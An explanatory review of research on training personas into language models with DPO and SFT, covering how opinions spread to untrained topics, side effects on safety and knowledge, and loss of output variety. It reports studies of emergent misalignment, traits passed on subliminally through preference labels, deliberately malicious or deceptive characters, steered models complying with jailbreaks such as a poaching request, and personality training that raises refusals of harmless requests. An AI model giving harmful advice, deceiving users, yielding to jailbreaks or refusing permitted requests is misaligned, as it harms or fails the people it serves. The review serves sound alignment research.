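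The task a model is given also affects how far a trait spreads. Askin and colleagues crossed three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), and used SFT to misalign a model on one combination at a time. Misalignment carried over more strongly to a new subject with the same task than to a new task with the same subject. The task should matter less if the model had simply become a different speaker. Part of the explanation is that a request for a summary leaves less room for bad advice. These results suggest that a persona trained on opinion questions is more likely to express unwanted opinions when answering other opinion questions than when summarising an economics article.

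### Whether preference pairs spread opinions too

All the models in those experiments learned from example answers. Training on the contrast between two answers could increase or reduce the spread.

Puri and Prakash made the closest comparison of the two methods, though with harmful advice instead of politics. They labelled the harmful answer as chosen in 1,000 preference pairs on either medicine or finance, and first used the pairs to train reward models. One of these, based on Llama 3.1 8B, had never preferred the harmful answer before training. Afterwards it preferred harmful answers in seven other domains, such as law and home safety, 86% of the time if its training pairs were medical and 97% if they were financial.

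A control model was trained on medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the chosen one was more polite. It preferred harmful answers only 9.5% of the time, so most of the effect came from the harmful content. The spread was weaker on broad questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, where the two harm-trained reward models preferred the harmful answer 17% and 37% of the time.

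Puri and Prakash trained ordinary language models on the same pairs, using either SFT on the chosen answers or DPO with beta at 0.1. The table shows how often each model gave the harmful answer the higher average log-probability per token, across all eight domains.

| Starting model | Training pairs | Before training | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Financial | 24.8% | 56.1% | 71.2% |
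| Llama 3.1 8B | Medical | 24.8% | 54.2% | 66.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | Financial | 22.5% | 47.4% | 30.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | Medical | 22.5% | 46.3% | 30.0% |

DPO changed Llama's ranking of answers more than SFT did, but it changed Qwen's much less than SFT did. When the models wrote their own answers to eight open questions, the SFT models gave misaligned answers 1.2–8% of the time, and the DPO models gave none in 800 attempts. Since DPO can make both answers in a pair less likely, a model can learn to rank harmful advice above sound advice and still write neither. Similarly, a persona's opinions on an untrained subject might shift on a multiple-choice test while it writes about that subject much as before.

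This is encouraging for DPO, but the test was small. Each model was trained once on 1,000 pairs, and a persona usually needs stronger training than that. The starting models also had safety training that works against harmful advice, but no comparable training prevents a model from expressing a conservative view on sentencing.

Preference labels can carry a trait even when the text of the answers has nothing to do with it. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had an ordinary Qwen 2.5 7B model continue lists of numbers in five ways. They gave a second copy of the model a prompt about loving a particular animal and measured how much this raised the probability of each list. The list with the largest increase became the chosen answer, and the one with the smallest the rejected answer. DPO on these pairs made the first model more likely to name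 cats as its favourite animal, and swapping the labels made it less likely. The gap between the two versions was about 11 times as large with DPO as with SFT.

DPO had an advantage in that comparison, with up to 30,000 examples against 10,000 for SFT, and the effect was weak for pandas. The result also may not extend from favourite animals to political opinions. Even so, when a model in character chooses between answers for preference training, its choices could pass on traits that appear in neither answer. Askin and colleagues found a similar effect outside preference training, where a misaligned teacher passed on its misalignment just by scoring text that the student had written.

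Training on human ratings may affect untrained opinions much less. One small, informal test used DPO to train four copies of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, each on everyday conversations rated by people in a different country (the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile or Mexico). No copy's answers to international opinion surveys moved reliably closer to those of people in its raters' country. With only about 600 pairs per country and such a small model, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

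Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, found that reward models trained on factual data tended to favour left-leaning statements. They trained models of three sizes on four datasets that pair true statements with false ones, after removing the little political content they found. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, and the gap was usually wider for larger models.

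The topics that contributed to this lean included climate and energy, where partisans disagree partly about facts, and labour unions, where they disagree mostly about values. On taxation and the death penalty, the right-leaning statements scored higher. Fulay and colleagues found that differences in wording between true and false statements probably explained the lean for only one of the four datasets. They left DPO to future work. Their result is about scores, and the experiment with harmful advice shows that a model can change how it ranks answers without changing what it writes.

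None of these studies trained a persona with DPO on one political subject and then measured its opinions on others. Agiza and colleagues' DPO models moved on the Political Compass, but their training posts ranged across politics, so nobody can tell which of the test's 62 statements covered untrained subjects. Weeber and colleagues also used DPO, but they trained on manifesto statements about many policies at once. It is also unknown whether DPO personas take extreme positions under leading questions more often than SFT personas, or whether a lower beta makes opinions spread further.

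The missing experiment would take little work, because Graham and colleagues have released their data. Each of their 200 questions already has a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer, which a developer could turn into preference pairs without writing anything new. The developer could train one model to prefer the right-leaning answer to the left-leaning one, a second to prefer the left-leaning answer to the right-leaning one, and a third to prefer the balanced answer to either. An open model such as Gemma would be a better choice than GPT-4.1, whose weights are not public. The developer could also run SFT on the same answers for comparison.

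DPO could cause more spread than SFT. Both answers in such a pair share a subject and an academic tone, so DPO learns mostly the difference in ideology, which other topics may share. But DPO can also reach a low loss by making the rejected economics answers less likely, which might leave the model's views on policing unchanged.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to mix in unrelated data. Graham and colleagues added 200 generic examples, such as coding and everyday requests, to the 200 economics answers and retrained their economics models. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift (+0.10 instead of +0.20), and all ten areas remained significantly to the left. The right-leaning model's average shift shrank to −0.02, with significant shifts in only two areas, the environment and science. They attribute the difference to GPT-4.1's original lean to the left. GPT-4.1 wrote the generic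 answers, so these may have pulled both models back towards that starting point.

Mixing also reduced the right-leaning model's extremity on far-right prompts from 0.40 to 0.22, compared with 0.14 for the original model. Graham and colleagues say that mixing barely changed the left-leaning model's extremity, but this comparison comes from the five-answer rerun, which used only the far-right prompts. Even without mixing, the left-leaning model scored no higher than the original on those prompts (0.12 against 0.14), so the effect of mixing on far-left extremity is unknown.

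For a persona trained with DPO, the equivalent would be to add preference pairs on other subjects, with the starting model's usual answer as the chosen response. These pairs would probably work best if they covered the opinions the developer wants to protect, but too many of them could weaken the persona. In Askin and colleagues' experiments, later training on harmless answers from almost any combination of subject and task removed nearly all the misalignment, including misalignment from other subjects and tasks, and such training might remove a persona just as easily.

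Rewriting the training answers in the tone of an ordinary assistant reduced the average shift from −0.20 to −0.13 for the right-leaning economics model and from +0.20 to +0.16 for the left-leaning one. But on two other tests, the assistant-tone version of the right-leaning model was further right than the academic version. It chose the left-coded answer 33% of the time in the forced-choice test, compared with 42% for the academic version. On the economic scale of the Political Compass, it scored +1.4, while the academic version stayed on the left at −4.0. An assistant's tone may make an opinion harder to see in prose without making the model any less likely to choose it.

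Before training, a developer can put a few training examples in a prompt and ask the starting model about other subjects. Graham and colleagues recommend this as a way to preview where opinions will spread that takes little compute. They used five examples at a time and told the model to keep the same perspective on all topics. The table compares the preview with the result of SFT.

| Area | Right-leaning: preview | Right-leaning: after SFT | Left-leaning: preview | Left-leaning: after SFT |
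|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | +0.11 | −0.31 | +0.19 | +0.18 |
| Environment | −0.11 | −0.22 | +0.15 | +0.19 |
| Health | +0.02 | −0.18 | +0.19 | +0.24 |
| Cultural taste | −0.04 | −0.11 | +0.15 | +0.21 |
| Average of ten areas | −0.01 | −0.20 | +0.15 | +0.20 |

For the left-leaning data, the preview captured about three-quarters of the eventual shift. For the right-leaning data, it showed almost no shift on average, and on criminal justice it showed a shift in the wrong direction. A shift in the preview is therefore a useful warning, but training can still shift opinions when the preview shows no change, particularly if the persona goes against the starting model's own lean.

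Zhang and colleagues tried to block the spread by freezing the general political neurons during fine-tuning, so that training could change only the rest. This reduced the spread to other topics by about 20% on average and preserved the effect on the trained topic. Freezing about 5% of the neurons was enough to get this reduction. Most of the spread remained, however, so the topics must share much more of the model than the neurons the team identified.

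DPO may itself be a remedy. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) describes a method that tests a model during fine-tuning, collects its misaligned answers, and uses them as the rejected answers in a DPO term added to the ordinary loss. Attempts to steer the model with good examples alone failed. The added steps lengthened training by about 3%. A persona developer could do the same with opinions, by asking the half-trained persona about subjects it isn't meant to cover and using the answers that have changed as the rejected ones.

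Nobody has tried this on political opinions, and they may be harder to contain than misalignment. *Emergent Alignment* suggests that the method works because misaligned weight settings are rare and easy to avoid once training has detected them. Weight settings that produce a mild lean on sentencing or schools are probably not rare. The method can also correct only the opinions that someone thinks to test. Graham and colleagues chose their areas by hand and acknowledge the same limit, so a persona that passes in all ten areas could still have shifted in an eleventh.

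## Effects on safety, knowledge and tone

Persona training can change more than a model's opinions. It can also affect how often the model refuses dangerous requests, how many questions it answers correctly and how it treats the user. A side effect of this kind has three possible causes:

- The preference pairs taught it, for instance because the chosen answers contained errors.
- Training moved the model so far from its reference that it disturbed unrelated abilities, whatever the pairs were about.
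- The persona itself has this effect, so a model with only a prompt to play the same character would show it too.

The remedy for a side effect depends on its cause. If faulty preference pairs cause it, a developer can correct them. If training has moved the model too far from the reference model, the developer can raise beta or stop training earlier. If the persona itself causes the side effect, the developer has to change the persona or accept the effect.

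### Training one value changes others

Arora and colleagues ran the broadest test with DPO, training eight models towards 15 values, one value at a time. To look for side effects on other values, they used a system prompt to ask each trained model for the value it had been trained towards, and had it write about political issues. The table shows the three values that appeared most often in the answers.

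| Trained value | Pretrained base models | Models already trained as assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity | Creativity, empathy, innovation | Creativity, innovation, inclusivity |
| Justice | Justice, fairness, equality | Justice, fairness, accountability |
| Engagement | Engagement, education, empathy | Inclusivity, engagement, understanding |
| Deception | Deception, accuracy, compliance | Transparency, accountability, understanding |
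| Violence | Compliance, empathy, understanding | Respect, understanding, inclusivity |

Some of these accompanying values are hardly side effects, because they are near-synonyms of the trained value, as when a model trained for creativity also seems innovative. Values that oppose the trained one are more surprising. Assistants trained for deception most often expressed transparency and accountability, and Arora and colleagues conclude that the assistants' earlier safety training took precedence.

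The lists rank values by how often they appeared, not by how much they increased. Essays on political issues tend to mention respect and fairness anyway, so transparency may have been just as common before the deception training. Subtracting the starting model's frequencies would show which values the training made more or less common.

Beta made a large difference for some values and almost none for others. The table gives the share of answers that expressed the trained value, averaged over all eight models.

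| Trained value | Beta 0.01 | Beta 0.1 | Beta 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 68.6% | 70.6% | 57.0% |
| Honesty | 59.0% | 24.6% | 16.0% |
| Justice | 58.9% | 50.4% | 49.9% |
| Open-mindedness | 55.2% | 16.6% | 15.8% |
| Privacy | 49.8% | 15.1% | 11.5% |
| Discretion | 28.1% | 4.6% | 5.3% |
| Deception | 5.9% | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| Violence | 3.0% | 3.5% | 3.3% |

Justice appeared in about half the answers even at the highest beta, so the prompt and the political subjects probably account for most of it. Open-mindedness, privacy and discretion became common only at the lowest beta.

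Arora and colleagues report side effects only for a beta of 0.1. At that setting, the model trained for open-mindedness expressed it less than a third as often as it did at 0.01. A developer who lowers beta to strengthen a persona may therefore see stronger side effects than the study found.

Arora and colleagues also retrained one model, the instruct version of Mistral, with ORPO instead of DPO. The rates at which the two versions expressed each value had an average correlation of 0.95, ranging from 0.77 for engagement to nearly 1 for justice. This is only weak evidence that the choice of method doesn't matter, because both versions started from the same model and would correlate strongly even if neither method had changed it much.

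### Refusals and human-like language

To test safety, Arora and colleagues gave the models about 500 harmful instructions from AdvBench. An LLM judge decided whether each answer made a reasonable attempt to comply. Models trained for empathy, honesty, legality or privacy refused more often than the original models. Those trained for violence or deception refused less often, and those trained for creativity complied most often.

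The content of the pairs may explain part of this. Two of the four source datasets were built partly to teach harmlessness, so the chosen answers for legality may often be refusals. The violence set probably has the opposite problem, because many of its pairs were swapped and some of those may reward a harmful answer. Creativity is harder to explain this way. The models may have treated harmful requests as creative writing tasks, but nobody has tested this.

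These results also don't isolate the effect of DPO, because only the trained models had a system prompt asking for the value. An instruction to be deceptive, for example, could reduce refusals on its own. In assistants, the prompt did more than DPO to bring out the values, so it may have produced most of the side effects too.

The comparison of tone has the same weakness. Arora and colleagues used AnthroBench, which looks for 14 human-like behaviours, such as claiming to have a body or a childhood. On average, models trained for any of the 15 values showed more empathy and more validation, which means affirming the user's opinions, feelings and experiences as legitimate. Some values also had effects of their own:

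- Models trained for empathy made more claims to be sentient and to have emotions.
- In Mistral, training for open-mindedness produced the most empathetic and emotional language.
- Also in Mistral, the humour-trained version claimed to have a physical form.

For every value, the trained models expressed fewer desires than the original models. Arora and colleagues attribute this to the original models' high scores.

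Since even the models trained for violence became more validating, the likely cause is something that all 15 versions shared. It could be the general style of the preference datasets, DPO itself or the presence of a system prompt. Training a model on an unselected sample of the same pairs would help distinguish these explanations.

Arora and colleagues describe the models as more sycophantic, but their test doesn't fully support that description. AnthroBench doesn't measure how often the models agreed with false claims, and a model can validate a user's distress without agreeing with one.

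### What "no degradation" means

Arora and colleagues found almost no change on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, and little on the mathematics test GSM8K, though the instruct version of Llama seems to have gained about five percentage points in mathematics. Results varied more on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. The average score fell by 5.6 points for the base version of Llama and rose by 4.2 for the instruct version.

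These figures are averages over 15 values, so a gain from one value can hide a loss from another. Training for honesty, for example, raised the instruct models' TruthfulQA scores. At a beta of 0.1, DPO alone had also barely changed how often assistants expressed the trained value, so there was little reason to expect it to damage their knowledge.

Stronger training for a similar trait may be more harmful. Arora and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on answers that GPT-4 had rephrased to sound warmer. Those models became more sycophantic and made more errors on TruthfulQA and medical questions. Arora and colleagues think their own models did not show these effects because the training used existing preference data designed to improve instruction following and question answering.

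Maiya and colleagues trained characters with DPO and then SFT, and tested three of them (the loving, "flourishing" and malicious ones) on five standard benchmarks. The table shows four of these benchmarks for two of the three models. WinoGrande tests common sense through ambiguous pronouns, and ARC has school science questions.

| Model and character | TruthfulQA | WinoGrande | ARC | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
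| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 45.9 | 72.6 | 59.2 | 67.4 |
| Llama, flourishing | 42.9 | 71.5 | 56.0 | 64.1 |
| Llama, loving | 45.4 | 71.6 | 58.4 | 65.3 |
| Llama, malicious | 34.1 | 68.8 | 41.9 | 53.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 54.7 | 59.5 | 59.0 | 74.1 |
| Qwen, flourishing | 47.9 | 70.2 | 61.3 | 74.2 |
| Qwen, loving | 47.4 | 70.0 | 60.5 | 74.4 |
| Qwen, malicious | 35.6 | 67.2 | 52.7 | 73.5 |

Maiya and colleagues conclude that character training does not degrade a model's abilities unless the character calls for it. This is mostly right for the two benign characters. Their Llama scores fell by at most 3.3 points, and several of the drops are within the margin of error. But all ten of their Llama scores fell, including those on the fifth benchmark, which suggests a small general loss.

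Qwen's TruthfulQA score is a clearer exception. It fell by about seven points for both benign characters, roughly four times the standard error of the difference. It is not obvious why training a gentle or principled character would make a model favour popular misconceptions.

Qwen's WinoGrande score rose by more than ten points for the benign characters and by almost eight for the malicious one. Training a model to mislead people is unlikely to have improved its common sense. The original Qwen may have handled the test's format badly, in which case training raised the score without improving the underlying ability. Some of the drops in score could also reflect format rather than ability.

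The malicious character did the most damage, lowering Llama's MMLU score by 13.5 points. Many of its training answers were deliberately wrong, which is enough to explain the drop. The benchmarks don't show whether Llama lost the knowledge or learned to prefer wrong answers. Retesting the malicious model with a prompt asking for accurate answers would help distinguish the two, since a model that has only learned to mislead might recover part of its score.

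In Qwen, the same character lowered the MMLU score by only 0.6 points but the TruthfulQA score by 19 points. The model had been trained to mislead its users, but a developer who ran only MMLU would have seen almost no degradation.

All five benchmarks are also multiple-choice tests, scored by the probability the model gives each option. The model doesn't write an answer, so the tests can't detect worse explanations, broken code or a failure to ask a necessary question. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge their set is not comprehensive and suggest adding programming, creative writing and longer practical tasks. They could also test more of the characters, because the impulsive one, who jumps to conclusions, seems more likely to make mistakes than the loving one.

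### Losing accuracy without any training

A persona can lower a model's scores without changing its weights. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested prompts that told a model it was an expert in some field. MMLU accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with the shortest description of the expert and to 66.3% with the longest.

The same kind of prompt improved results on some other tasks. On MT-Bench, where a judge scores written answers out of 10, expert prompts raised the score for extracting information by 0.65 points but lowered the coding score by the same amount. A prompt to act as a safety monitor raised the refusal rate from 53.2% to 70.9% on a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona prompt pushes the model towards following instructions,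 which helps with format and refusals but interferes with recalling facts.

With expert prompts, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on the social science questions in MMLU fell from 77.3% to 21.8%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so forgetting alone can't explain the drop. The model may also have picked one letter too often or given answers in a form that the scoring program couldn't read.

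These results provide a baseline for trained personas. If a trained expert persona loses three points on MMLU and the starting model loses the same amount when prompted to play that expert, the loss probably comes from playing the expert rather than from the change in weights.

Hu and colleagues also trained the expert behaviour into a LoRA adapter by teaching the model to match the answers it gave when prompted with a persona. This lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's MMLU accuracy from 71.7% to 67.4%, although Llama and Mistral lost almost nothing. They then added a gate, a small classifier that switches the adapter on or off for each question. Qwen kept its original 71.7% because the gate left the adapter off for nearly all the MMLU questions. The same design could let a model with a party persona answer factual questions without the adapter, but the user might notice the change of voice.

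### Training objectives compared

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six training methods on data that contained no persona, covering school mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity. They then measured how strongly the trained models agreed with statements typical of three "dark" personality traits: Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy.

For Llama 3.1 8B, most changes were too small to distinguish from chance until after training on about 400,000 tokens of mathematics. Between 400,000 and 800,000 tokens, SFT increased agreement with the dark traits most, and DPO also clearly increased it. ORPO and KL-regularised training, which penalises movement away from a reference model, caused no measurable drift at any point.

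This is the best evidence that movement alone can change a model's character, since correct solutions to mathematics problems contain nothing Machiavellian. Scores for truthfulness, toxicity and gender bias stayed mostly stable in the same models, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the drift.

The experiment is less conclusive about which objective is safest. DPO and ORPO used rejected answers, some of them unsafe, while plain SFT used no rejected answers. The paper's formula for DPO also leaves out the reference model. If the training code followed that formula, the result may not apply to standard DPO.

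The ORPO model may have drifted less because it learned less. After training on 800,000 tokens, it solved 60.0% of the mathematics problems. A model trained with inoculation prompting, a variant of SFT in which some training prompts explicitly request bad behaviour, solved 73.5% and drifted about as much as the SFT model. A fairer comparison would stop training each model when it reached the same accuracy on these problems.

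Vennemeyer and colleagues also used five kinds of jailbreak to try to get the trained models to answer harmful requests. They report that, after long training, SFT and DPO left models the most vulnerable. But averaged over all lengths of training on mathematics, the attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time against models trained with ORPO, 8.5% with SFT, 9.1% with DPO and 11.5% with KL-regularised training. On the other three subjects, the success rates for all six methods were between 10.8% and 12.4%, with overlapping margins of error. KL-regularised training therefore prevented drift towards dark traits but gave no general protection against jailbreaks.

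Maiya and colleagues used about 6 million tokens in the DPO stage for each character, more than seven times as many as the longest run here, but they also added an SFT term and a KL penalty to DPO. If Vennemeyer and colleagues are right about what limits drift, those terms may help to explain why training the benign characters did so little damage. Confirming this would require running the same personality test on those characters.

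### Prompting, steering and training compared

*Psychological Steering in LLMs* compared ways of giving a model an emotion, such as joy or anger. The table shows representative results for Llama 3.1 8B. The second column gives the share of written answers that expressed the intended emotion, and GPT-4o rated fluency and coherence out of 5.

| Method | Intended emotion | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
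| None | – | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Prompt with examples | 87.3% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Activation steering | 74.6% | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| SFT | 73.5% | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| DPO | 57.8% | 4.5 | 3.8 |

DPO did worst, but the comparison with SFT is uneven. The SFT model trained for 2,048 steps on plain sentences rewritten in an emotional tone. The DPO model trained for 128 steps on human-written texts labelled by emotion. These texts differ in many ways besides emotion, so the training pairs may have caused DPO's poor result.

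Training for longer with DPO made the text less coherent. In Gemma 3 4B, going from 128 to 1,024 steps raised the share of answers with the intended emotion from 44.1% to 55.6%, but coherence fell from 4.0 to 1.8. The same model trained with SFT still scored 3.7 for coherence after 4,096 steps. This pattern is consistent with DPO moving the model too far from its starting point, although noisy preference pairs could have made the damage worse.

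In a broad set of safety and fairness tests, Llama became easier to jailbreak when activation steering made it joyful. The original model refused to say where to find protected species for poaching, but the joyful one cheerfully listed the habitats of mountain gorillas and sea turtles. Joyful prompts also weakened safety, so the emotion itself was probably part of the cause.

The angry persona used more toxic language than the original model but was better at protecting private data. In one test, it refused to give a stranger someone's phone PIN, which the original model had disclosed.

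Lasting personality traits also had side effects, which depended on the method. SFT for neuroticism made the model easier to jailbreak, while steering it towards agreeableness made it more likely to endorse stereotypes. The personality tests did not include DPO, so it is unknown whether training on preference pairs for the same traits would have these effects.

A change of tone can also cause scoring errors. In one test, a joyful answer about crime in Berlin treated a stereotype as a misconception, but spent so long celebrating the fall of the Berlin Wall that the judge marked it as a failure. Some tests mark anything longer than "yes" or "no" as wrong. Sarcastic or poetic characters could easily lose points in the same way, so people should read a sample of the failed answers before attributing them to a loss of safety or knowledge.

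### Personality training as a safety method

Personality training can also have beneficial side effects. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) used it to make models safer. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer "I do not agree with this statement" to 66 descriptions of undesirable traits, such as "I insult people". None of the training examples mentioned a dangerous request.

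They used latent adversarial training instead of DPO. At each step, an algorithm searches for a small change to the model's activations that would make it agree with the statement. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model disagrees despite that change.

After 30 training steps, harmful requests almost never succeeded, either directly or through five kinds of jailbreak. Scores on knowledge and mathematics tests stayed close to the original model's, but they began to fall after step 30, so Merzouk and colleagues stopped there. The method can improve safety without a large loss of ability, but only if the developer monitors both and stops training in time.

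A model that refuses everything would resist every attack, so Merzouk and colleagues also tested harmless requests that sound dangerous. Personality training raised the refusal rate on these from 53% to 66%, while the standard method, training directly on harmful requests, raised it to 99%. Arora and colleagues tested only harmful requests, so their empathy- and legality-trained models may also have become too cautious.

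The study's control experiments are even more useful for persona research. Merzouk and colleagues trained one model with the agreements and disagreements shuffled at random, one with them reversed, and one on traits unrelated to safety. All of these models could eventually resist harmful requests, but only after their scores on a short version of MMLU fell severely. At the same level of safety, the original method kept at least 19% more of the MMLU score than any variation.

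Resistance to attack is weak evidence that a model has learned a better character, because even a model trained to *agree* that it insults people could resist attacks. The content of the statements mainly affected how much ability the model kept. Every training answer in the main experiment was a disagreement, so the model could have learned a general habit of saying no. A further control could test this by training the model to disagree with 66 trivial statements, such as ones about favourite colours.

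### Telling the causes apart

To separate the effects of content, movement and the persona itself, a developer needs to compare several versions of the model. The table shows how this would work, using invented knowledge-test scores for a character whose training answers contain mistakes.

| Version | What could lower the score | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 70 |
| Starting model with a persona prompt | Persona | 67 |
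| Model trained on an unrelated preference | Movement | 69 |
| Persona model trained on pairs with the mistakes corrected | Persona and movement | 66 |
| Persona model trained on the original pairs | Persona, movement and content | 58 |

In this example, playing the character lowers the score by three points and movement lowers it by one, which explains the four points lost by the model with corrected pairs. Mistakes in the pairs account for the other eight points, so correcting them would be the best remedy. Real effects may not simply add up. If the model with corrected pairs had scored 60, the persona and the movement would be making each other's effects worse.

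The unrelated preference could be a harmless one, such as for slightly more polite answers to ordinary questions. The winner of each pair could instead be chosen at random, but the effects of such pairs partly cancel out, so training on them might barely change the model.

The trained versions being compared should be equally far from the starting model. KL divergence from the starting model, measured on ordinary prompts unrelated to the persona, is a better guide to this distance than the number of training steps or tokens, because some preference pairs move a model much further than others. The developer can save copies throughout training and compare those with similar KL divergence.

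With a LoRA adapter, the developer can also make weaker versions of the persona without new training, by multiplying the adapter's weight change by 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. They can then plot the strength of the persona and of the side effect at each setting. If the persona is already clear at 0.5 but refusals keep falling as the multiplier rises to 1, the full adapter changes the model more than the persona requires, and the weaker version is the better choice.

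## Loss of variety and of other roles

A single answer can reveal a missed refusal or a wrong fact. A loss of variety shows up only when someone compares many answers, and it takes three forms:

- The persona gives nearly the same answer every time it receives a question.
- The persona becomes a caricature. One typical or extreme view replaces the range of views that its real supporters hold.
- The model becomes worse at playing any other role.

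### Counting positions

Suppose a party's supporters hold five positions on immigration, ordered from loosest to strictest. A developer asks the party's persona the same question many times and sorts its answers into those five positions.

| | Shares of the five positions | Entropy | Effective number of positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 10%, 25%, 30%, 25%, 10% | 1.51 nats | 4.5 |
| Persona | 2%, 3%, 5%, 20%, 70% | 0.90 nats | 2.5 |

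Entropy is −Σ s log s, where s is each position's share. The exponential of the entropy is the effective number of positions, which is the number of equally common positions that would have the same entropy. The persona has lost almost half the variety of positions found among its supporters.

The persona's answers have also moved to the strict end. Entropy doesn't reflect this move because it ignores the order of the shares. Comparing the two rows position by position does show it, since 60% of the persona's answers would have to change position to match the supporters'.

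### Why a low beta favours a few answers

The best model under DPO multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/beta), so a low beta magnifies small differences in reward. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what happens when the people who label the pairs disagree. If a share s of them prefers one answer to another, the Bradley–Terry model sets the difference in reward at log [s/(1 − s)]. Dividing by beta and taking the exponential gives

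odds of the preferred answer = reference odds × [s/(1 − s)]^(1/β)

With 80% agreement and a beta of 0.1, the multiplier is 4 to the power of 10, or about a million. If the reference model found both answers equally likely, the best model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time.

The same formula extends to the five positions. The table assumes that the reference model gives them equal probability and that each position's share of supporters matches how often raters would pick it as the best.

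| Beta | Shares under the best model | Effective number of positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10%, 25%, 30%, 25%, 10% | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 0%, 12%, 76%, 12%, 0% | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 0%, 0%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.0 |

At a beta of 0.1, a common setting in persona training, a lead of five percentage points becomes a large majority.

Persona pairs can shift the odds even further, because their labels usually contain no disagreement. If the chosen answer always follows the party line, s is 1 and the formula sets no upper limit on the odds at any beta. In practice, training ends long before the odds become infinite.

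Slocum and colleagues propose a variant of DPO with separate settings for variety and for closeness to the reference model. They trained Mistral 7B with both methods and collected 32 answers to each of 60 statements from the Political Compass Test. Their variant produced a wider spread of opinions than DPO. Raising the DPO model's sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, widened the spread about as much but filled the text with stray fragments. The variant's answers stayed readable, although one sample includes a seemingly invented quotation attributed to Frantz Fanon.

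Reinforcement learning can narrow a model in a similar way. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes eight toy models trained with a right-or-wrong reward. Nearly all their output became valid, while its entropy fell towards zero.

### Variety after preference optimisation

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* measured how much variety two branches of Olmo 3 lost at each stage of post-training. Each model wrote 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, and the researchers calculated how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the changes as percentages of the base model's variety.

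| Branch | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Training the Think branch on the answers of two teacher models left little variety for DPO to remove. The Instruct branch started from the Think model after SFT and regained some variety from a broader set of examples, but DPO then removed much more than it had from the Think branch. The effect of DPO on a persona may therefore depend on how varied the starting model's answers are.

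In story writing, the Think branch's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so counting different words would have hidden the loss. *TokenRatio* (2026) found a milder version of this pattern on 100 general prompts, where DPO models used a somewhat wider vocabulary than SFT models but gave answers that were more alike.

Some of the lost variety consists of mistakes. When the researchers compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss in Olmo remained on one programming test, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions. Political opinions have no answer key, so researchers can't separate mistakes from valid differences in the same way. On PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes contested topics, the Think branch lost 78% of its variety, but it isn't possible to tell from the measurements which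 views disappeared.

These experiments all trained general assistants rather than personas, so they are only indirect evidence of how preference optimisation affects a model trained as a party or a character.

### From a range of views to a caricature

Real partisans don't take the same side on every question. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) coded respondents' answers to 46 political questions as +1 for conservative and −1 for liberal, so a respondent's variance ranges from 0 for always taking the same side to 1 for splitting evenly. Strong Republicans and strong Democrats averaged 0.61, which means taking one side on roughly four questions in five. A persona that follows its party on all 46 questions would be more partisan than most of the party's strongest supporters.

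Caricature can apparently arise without any training. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) describes simulated American partisans built from survey statements. When given the full set of statements, the simulated partisans attributed every positive trait to their own party and every negative trait to the other. Their feelings about the parties and candidates were also more polarised than those of the survey respondents. The gap in traits shrank only after the researchers removed the statement of party identity.

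*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that more complex persona descriptions made simulated behaviour less varied, so adding detail is not a reliable way to restore variety. It also found that the mix of attributes mattered much more than the length of the prompt.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, studied role-play models trained with SFT and reinforcement learning, not DPO. They described 1,144 invented people by 26 attributes each and had eight models answer a 44-question personality test as each person. One model was Llama 3.1 8B after SFT on literary characters. Llama effectively used 3.4 of the five answer options per question before that training and 1.4 afterwards. The trained model chose the middle option 84% of the time.

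They also measured how much of the human range the simulated people covered, as the share of real respondents who had a simulated person close to them. SFT reduced this coverage from 47% to 16% in Llama and from 64% to 56% in Qwen3 32B. A related Qwen model also trained with reinforcement learning covered only 38%. However, on moral questions the same role-play version of Llama used more of the answer scale than any other model, so a single questionnaire can give the wrong impression.

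The models that followed their assigned traits most closely also exaggerated them. Xiao and colleagues divided the gap between simulated people assigned high and low levels of a trait by the spread within each group. Qwen3 32B scored 13.7. Their benchmark, which counts 2 as "huge", comes from ordinary differences between human groups and is too strict for models told to be high or low. If people were sorted into thirds by their scores on a normally distributed trait, the ratio for the top and bottom thirds would be about 4. Qwen's is more than three times that. SFT reduced the ratio in both model families, so it made the simulated populations narrower without making them more polarised.

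### One approach for every situation

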